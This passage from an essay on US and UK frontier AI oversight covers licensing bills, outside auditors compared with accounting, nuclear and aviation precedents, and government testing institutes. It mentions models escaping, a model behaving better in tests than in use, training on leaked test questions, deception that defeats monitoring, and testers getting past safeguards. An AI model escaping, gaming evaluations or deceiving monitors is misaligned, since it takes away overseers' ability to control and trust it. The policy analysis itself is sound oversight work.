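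| Amodei's essay | Agency or authorized private tester | Government | Release after testing |
| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluator | Federal court | Release |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI | Developer | Release |

OpenAI's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology marked up, is weaker than the 1938 drug law, under which Kelsey could refuse to approve a drug. CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline.

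Other bills would give the government a power like the FAA's to ground a fleet, but would not require certification before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system and require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. House lawmakers introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

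Emergency powers attract less opposition than licensing. Reason (2025) quoted Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." A year later the foundation published a favorable review of the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Under a suspension power, a developer doesn't have to do anything until something looks wrong. The power also depends on officials noticing problems in time, and they may miss many if no rule requires the developer to share its evidence.

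### Voluntary review, with export controls behind it

Officially, the Trump administration has rejected licensing. Its June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government 30 days of access to new frontier models. The lobbying firm ML Strategies notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

The export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline came the same month. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" and says the review process is now voluntary in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, because a company thinking of declining the 30-day review now knows that the government can take its model off the market by other means.

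This form of licensing, though, lacks most of the features that make the FDA's power tolerable. A drug company knows which studies it needs and roughly when to expect an answer, and it can appeal a refusal. The Center for American Progress complains that the White House has refused to publish its framework for AI models, so outsiders cannot check a decision against a standard. Appeals are also difficult, because the main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the law companies use to challenge agencies in court.

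Secrecy makes favoritism easier, and the think tank fears that Trump would use control over releases to punish his enemies. Favoritism is a common objection to licensing, but here it is a reason to pass a proper statute. Published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder for a president to hold back one company's model while approving its rival's, though an official who wants to please the president can still find one application incomplete and another satisfactory.

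The episode also showed a limit of any system that requires approval before release. Amazon found the way around Fable's safeguards after the model's public release. An approval system would have helped only if its testers had found the flaw in the few weeks they would have had before release.

### What approval needs, and how well AI fits

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation by two powers that reinforce each other. The regulator requires tests, and it uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because the company cannot sell without approval, the regulator can dictate how the tests are run. The company also expects to submit more products later, so it has reason to keep a good reputation with the regulator. That incentive should be strong in AI, where the same few developers would return within months.

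Drug approval also depends on conditions that people rarely mention when they ask for an "FDA for AI." The regulator must be able to identify the product and the companies making it. It needs tests that measure known dangers, and it must be able to tell whether companies are running them and whether anyone is developing products in secret. It also gets help from doctors who control prescriptions, insurers who decline to pay for unapproved treatments, and patients who sue.

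The first difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a drug, keeps changing. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients who took it. A developer can train a model further, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it do things it could not do when it was tested. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes create a new product that needs new approval. One answer, borrowed from aviation, is to require approval for changes and a full review for large ones. But a small change to an aircraft usually has a small effect, while a little extra training can strip out a model's safeguards. An AI rule would therefore need to define a large change by what the model can do afterward, not by how much work the change took.

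Uncertainty is harder to deal with for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they have decades of statistics on how often it occurs and what happens next. Carpenter and Ezell separate two problems for AI. One is the situation the economist Frank Knight described, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The other is that people may not even be able to complete the list. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, mostly covers misbehavior that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that regulators ran on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

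The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports compulsory testing and the Great American AI Act draft, but concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. An agency can still catch dangers it knows how to test for, such as help with a biological weapon. But its approval would mean much less than the FDA's, and the public might not realize that. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine a model ending the world does not by itself justify the harshest rule.

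AI can also harm people who don't choose to use it. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, so a country can protect its residents by keeping it out. But a model developed abroad, or a stolen copy, could harm people in a country that had refused to approve it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicine. They also give a reason to worry less that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but became stricter over time.

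Other conditions look easier to meet. Only a few companies build frontier models, and training one takes so much computation that datacenter operators could notice it. But AI has far fewer oversight staff than finance, where American agencies had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Approval is easier to run when there are only a few companies to oversee, but it may also keep new ones from entering. Compliance costs that OpenAI can afford could stop a new competitor, which is one reason to be suspicious when incumbents ask for licensing. Computation and revenue thresholds reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but they also exempt a small company that modifies a powerful model and makes it more dangerous.

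Carpenter and Ezell say the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but they do not call approval impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it began with inspecting and removing products already on sale. Lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting, could similarly help regulators learn what to test for. But Carpenter and Ezell also raise a serious objection to this gradual approach. If the worst risks materialize while regulators are still learning, there may be no good way to recover. That is a reason to give an agency emergency powers early, as SAFE AI would, even if the agency's tests are immature.

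### Proof of benefit and monitoring after release

Since 1962, drug companies have had to prove to the FDA that their products work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, considered how this might apply to AI in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It valued the FDA for generating information as well as for deciding which drugs can be sold, because companies run trials for the agency that they would otherwise skip. It also wanted regulators to ask whether AI products work, as well as whether they are dangerous.

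Most of the AI proposals drop the FDA's requirement that a product be shown to work. Amodei's four tests all measure danger. The FRONTIER Act keeps a limited version of the requirement by having auditors weigh benefit against risk. A full version would be hard to write for general-purpose models, since the FDA approves a drug for a stated use and a chatbot has no single use for which its developer could prove it works.

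Aviation shows that approval can work without proof of benefit. The FAA lets airlines decide whether another airliner is needed. It can do this because it has a demanding numerical safety standard of one failure in a billion hours. AI regulators have no equivalent. Without a numerical standard or any evidence of benefit, an official deciding whether to approve a risky model would have little to go on except personal judgment.

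The proposals keep more of the monitoring after release. Amodei wants developers to report safety incidents promptly. According to the Washington Examiner op-ed, the draft Great American AI Act would have private verifiers track risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. That is a firmer schedule than the FDA's follow-up studies have had in practice.

A developer can easily switch off a dangerous model for everyone if it runs only on the developer's computers, as Anthropic could with Fable. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a regulator cannot recover those copies by giving the developer an order. For those models, a regulator can do almost nothing after release, so its decision has to come before.

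## Audits and tests by outside organizations

The FDA and the FAA mostly judge evidence that the manufacturer produces. Many of the AI proposals would have an outside organization produce that evidence, or at least check it. The value of such a check depends on a chain of arrangements:

1. Somebody decides who may act as an auditor, and can withdraw that permission.
2. Somebody chooses the auditor for a particular company and pays it.
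3. The auditor gets access to certain documents, staff and systems.
4. It compares what it finds with the company's own plan or with an outside standard.
5. It reports to the company, a regulator or the public.
6. A bad report has consequences, such as a fine or a higher insurance premium, or it has none.

One weak link can spoil the others. An auditor with complete access is of little use if it is afraid of losing the client.

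### Accounting after Enron

Enron chose its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, and paid it about $52 million in 2000. More than half of that was for consulting and other non-audit work. When Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off the account. The big accounting firms also reviewed one another's work. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

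Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent board members now does the hiring, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. An auditor cannot sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. It is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its standards. Any firm that audits a listed company must register with it. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reviewing the working papers of selected audits. It can fine a firm or bar an individual from auditing listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory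 fee on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the auditors it inspects for funding.

In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They pick some audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still a poor result after two decades of oversight. The best evidence that inspection helps comes from a 2016 study in which Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed the board's inspections with those whose governments blocked them. He found that the auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls.

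Auditors can cheat on inspections. Former employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board helped KPMG learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned an evaluator's test questions in advance could similarly train its model to pass them.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission said nuclear operators should set and police their own standards. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant and scores it from 1 to 5. INPO gives the result to the company's chief executive and has announced scores at meetings of the industry's chief executives.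 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read INPO's reports, but the public cannot.

Competitors rarely submit to inspections like those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but nuclear operators share the costs of one another's accidents. If damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, federal law makes every reactor operator contribute. The utilities also own a joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's scores when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

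INPO also needed the regulator. It criticized Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment, and two of the company's top executives left early in 1988.

Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed, where leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

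AI developers lack most of what made INPO work. They have no joint insurer, and an accident at one company might send its customers to another. Most electric utilities in 1979, by contrast, had local monopolies and could share their methods without losing business. Ordinary insurers may not make up for the lack of a joint one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies, and others to sell special cover for it.

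### Boeing as its own inspector

The FAA used to appoint many of the manufacturers' engineers who did certification work on its behalf, but a program it created in 2005 let Boeing select and manage its own. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 employees in this role, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen. Brundage and colleagues say Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts.

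Both MAX crashes began when a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its findings in September 2020. Several concerned information that never reached the FAA or did not lead it to act:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Regulators assumed a pilot would respond in four. Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not report it.
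- Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave the software out of pilots' manuals, and the officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful.
- Boeing learned in 2017 that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It kept delivering them and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.
- After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA let it keep flying.

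According to Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing engineers representing the FAA perceived undue pressure from management in the company's own surveys, and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. This may be one reason the engineers kept quiet.

The FAA's own analysts had made the estimate behind its decision after the first crash, so delegation doesn't explain that decision. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had also found in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of the certification system. That December, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers' employees can still make findings for the FAA, but at large manufacturers the FAA must approve those employees and assign them advisers from its own staff. A supervisor who interferes with their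 work can face a penalty. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine the assumptions behind a new critical feature before delegating findings about that feature.

Most of the AI proposals avoid Boeing's most obvious conflict of interest because the evaluators would work for a separate organization. A milder conflict could still arise if that organization relied on the developer for its next contract.

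### Licensed verifiers in the federal bills

Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license private auditors known as IVOs, and each large developer would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director could order audits beyond the regular two a year. Besides checking compliance, an IVO would judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. This matters because a company can fully comply with a bad plan. Unless Congress renewed it, the audit requirement would lapse after three years, so a developer would face at most six regular audits.

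The sponsors argue that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Private auditors can also pay their staff more. But CAISI would still need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one, and its current appropriation is $15 million, a small fraction of what the draft would authorize.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they were following their own safety frameworks. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would not need a license. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result.

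A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, including for models it only used internally. The process would run as follows:

1. The IVO asks for whatever unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, and the developer has to provide them promptly.
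2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
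5. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it.

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good precaution, because the developer then can't get the findings softened before the government sees them. The lead assessor would also have to sign the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that personal signatures improve results.

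The consequences are weaker. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or ignoring a deadline, but the text does not expressly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The Commerce Secretary's suspension power would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk.

An IVO would also have a large say in its own standard. Each applicant for a license would propose the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation likes this because the law would not fix detailed technical standards. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers.

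Competition among verifiers would be less welcome if developers used it to find the most lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment rule alone achieved.

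FRONTIER leaves most of its rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley's rules for accounting, the July text does not itself require developers to change IVOs periodically or have independent directors hire them, and it does not limit what else an IVO can sell a developer.

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO might respond by listing every conceivable problem, which would protect its license but make its reports less useful. People harmed in a catastrophe, however, could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues support some protection from lawsuits because auditors have far less money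 than developers and might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems, but they want that protection to depend on following good practice. FRONTIER's protection applies to any IVO that held a license when it did the assessment.

### Certification for legal protection, and an industry regulator

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed in 2025 that certification be optional. The government would license private bodies that write safety standards, and a developer could choose one to certify it and audit it every year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier withdrew its approval. The government would periodically audit the certifiers and could revoke their licenses.

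How many developers would join depends on how much they fear such lawsuits. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, the protection is worth little, and the least careful companies have the least reason to volunteer for an audit. If courts often hold them responsible, the protection is valuable but removes a reason to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately does harm that even good practices could not have prevented. They warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

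Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modeled on FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms. The White House was also considering FINRA as a model for AI in July. FINRA writes rules that the SEC must approve, examines its members' records, and can fine or expel them. Firms generally have to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the public, so the power to expel them gives it far more control over its members than a trade association has.

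FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel any one of them and keep operating. A similar body for frontier AI might have only six major members. If one of them supplied a fifth of the body's budget and much of its technical staff, expelling that company would be very hard. An examiner's scope also matters. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA later said was outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that examined only released products could likewise miss problems in models that companies use internally.

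### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues write that an evaluator can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company, which may have a riskier version running internally or may change the model's safeguards a week later. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much a clean audit report rules out.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
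|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some view of the model's inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
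| 3. High | Years; every model and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. Several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that would gain business from such rules, but the paper states openly how little the cheaper audits can prove.

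Even the highest cost estimates are small for a company that FRONTIER would class as very large, since it would have spent an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI. A shortage of qualified people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

FRONTIER's access rules would support roughly level 2 and perhaps parts of level 3. Its payment rules would not meet level 3, which requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also note that other industries consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialized AI auditor would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

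### Voluntary arrangements in late 2026

Developers have started to give outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to act. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the resident examiners who work inside large banks.

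The comparison with resident bank examiners describes METR's access better than its authority. A resident examiner is a public employee whom the bank cannot send away, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish what it finds, but it has no legal right to stay at Anthropic and no power to make the company fix anything.

OpenAI followed a month later with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A negotiated scope can leave out the system that most needs checking, so readers need to know what the assessors could not examine as well as what they found.

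The White House has its own voluntary accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the accord set no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. By the same day, each is to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

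Oddly, the auditors are to be in place a month before the standards they might check. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. The accord may still be useful if it gets companies to work out access and confidentiality terms before a law requires them to.

### The schemes compared, and who checks the auditors

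| Scheme | Who licenses the auditor | Who chooses and pays | What it may see | What it checks against | Who reads the report | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts since 2002 | PCAOB registers it | Independent directors choose; company pays | Financial records and controls | Outside accounting rules | Public | Investor reaction, SEC action |
| INPO | No separate license | Operators fund INPO jointly | Plant, staff and records | INPO's standards | Chief executive, insurer, NRC | Peer pressure, higher premiums |
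| Boeing's certification staff before 2020 | FAA authorized Boeing's unit | Boeing | Design and test data | FAA rules | Boeing and FAA | FAA could refuse approval |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | Developer | Unredacted records, staff, systems | The law, and whether the plan is adequate | CAISI, participating state attorneys general | Fines, court orders |
| FRONTIER, large developers | Nobody | Developer | Records, staff, systems | Developer's own plan | Government; public with redactions | Fines for breaking the plan |
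| FRONTIER, very large developers | Under Secretary | Developer | Unredacted records, staff, systems | Whether safeguards are adequate | Government; public with redactions | Recommendations; possible suspension if danger is imminent |
| Ball's proposal | Government commission | Developer | Whatever the certifier requires | Certifier's standards | Certifier | Loss of legal protection |
| A body that copied FINRA | Government supervises it | Members fund it jointly | Members' records | Its own rules, with government approval | The body and its supervisor | Fines, expulsion |
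| Embedded evaluators | Nobody | Company chooses | Employee-like access at Anthropic; agreed scope at OpenAI | Evaluator's methods, within the agreement | Company; public with redactions | Publicity |
| White House accord | Nobody | Company | Whatever the company agrees to | Company's controls | Company's board | No legal penalty |

The voluntary schemes copy finance's use of outside auditors but not its oversight of them. FRONTIER does the same for large developers below its top tier, since nobody would license their auditors or inspect the auditors' work. Under the accord, a company could hire an auditor with no experience of testing AI models, and no public body would be responsible for objecting.

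For the largest developers, FRONTIER copies part of how the PCAOB works. The Under Secretary would license IVOs and set minimum requirements for their assessments, and could see the supporting materials on request or order a new assessment to check an earlier one. But the July text does not require routine inspections of IVOs' work, and its fines apply to developers, so the main sanction against a careless IVO would be revoking its license. Ball's plan would oversee the auditors more closely, because the government would periodically audit every certifier.

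Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled more closely on the PCAOB. It could accredit and discipline AI auditors, and the government would approve its standards. It could inspect an audit by, for example, having another auditor repeat it with the same access. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board.

A regulator that can only revoke licenses may be reluctant to do so when there are few auditors. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms, and when federal prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters three years later, they settled with the firm, partly because an indictment might have left only three. AI evaluation already has a similar problem. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, is quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan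 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as saying that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies," which may not support many specialized auditors. The power to fine an IVO or bar one of its assessors would let the Under Secretary penalize the organization when closing it would leave a developer with no auditor.

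## Government institutes that test AI models

The American and British governments have employed their own AI testers since 2023, although a licensed market of AI auditors does not exist yet. CAISI tests models for the United States, and the AI Security Institute does so for the United Kingdom. Neither has a statutory basis, and companies give them access to models by agreement.

### What the testers can and cannot do

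A developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to attack a computer network, testers can't tell whether it could do so if someone got past the refusal.

Testers also try to get past models' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and had got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

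The institute tells the developer what it found, briefs other officials and publishes some of its work. CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies and test in classified settings, so unlike most private evaluators, it can use the government's knowledge of weapons without making it public.

The institutes lack powers that the US car safety regulator has. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency can buy its test cars from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent, but an institute has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model. The institute has no legal remedy if the developer refuses, supplies a weaker version or releases the model before the tests are finished. It also cannot set binding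 limits on what a model may do.

### CAISI since 2023

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in NIST. The institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Later that year, it tested models from both companies jointly with the UK institute.

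In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the body as CAISI, which renegotiated its agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

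In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter within weeks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). NIST lists later reports on Chinese models and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027, so ABC News overstated the pause when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

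In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House officials. Supporters think the change could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry.

That autumn the body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. The center therefore already does some promotional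 work, although it has no regulatory role.

The export controls on Mythos and Fable showed that the government did not have to give CAISI's findings much weight. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the tests had little influence on the decision. Senior White House and Treasury officials, business leaders and a former presidential adviser had more influence.

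### The UK institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the United States founded its own, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK institute has had much steadier support than its US counterpart, CAISI. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer problems, but it may have reported some that the companies left out, especially if they came from classified tests.

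| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably a few dozen; less than a third of the UK total | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Annual budget | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with a loan | £66 million |
| Testing so far | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department directives and voluntary agreements | Government policy and voluntary agreements |
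| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The testing figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI may evaluate the same model more than once. Trahan's office calls CAISI's $15 million an appropriation, but Transformer explains that it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The UK institute has about six times as much money as CAISI if the loan is counted, and about eight times as much if it is not.

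The UK institute has more money but has still had problems with its testing. In August 2026 Eastern Eye reported that the institute had halted some of its testing after incidents during evaluations, none of which caused harm outside the tests. The institute admitted that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision, and it suspended further tests of Mythos.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls Britain's institute highly effective but warns that its early access to models is under threat because it relies on the labs' goodwill. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop dangerous ones (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

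The British government seems undecided about closing those gaps. In October it proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

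### Putting CAISI into law

A statute could do as little as stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing CAISI, or it could make developers submit to its tests.

The Great American AI Act draft goes somewhat beyond the minimum. CAISI would still test models, but private auditors it licensed would do the mandatory checks. The draft authorizes $100 million a year, which Congress would have to appropriate separately.

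In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill from Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a ceiling that House appropriators had set. With $20 million a year, CAISI would have less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget.

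The narrower bill would give CAISI more security but no power over developers. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, the same week the Great American AI Act draft came out. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

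The Institute for Security and Technology's markup describes the result as a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. That would still be useful, since few companies would want to publish a government warning and then ignore it. But the markup calls this the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

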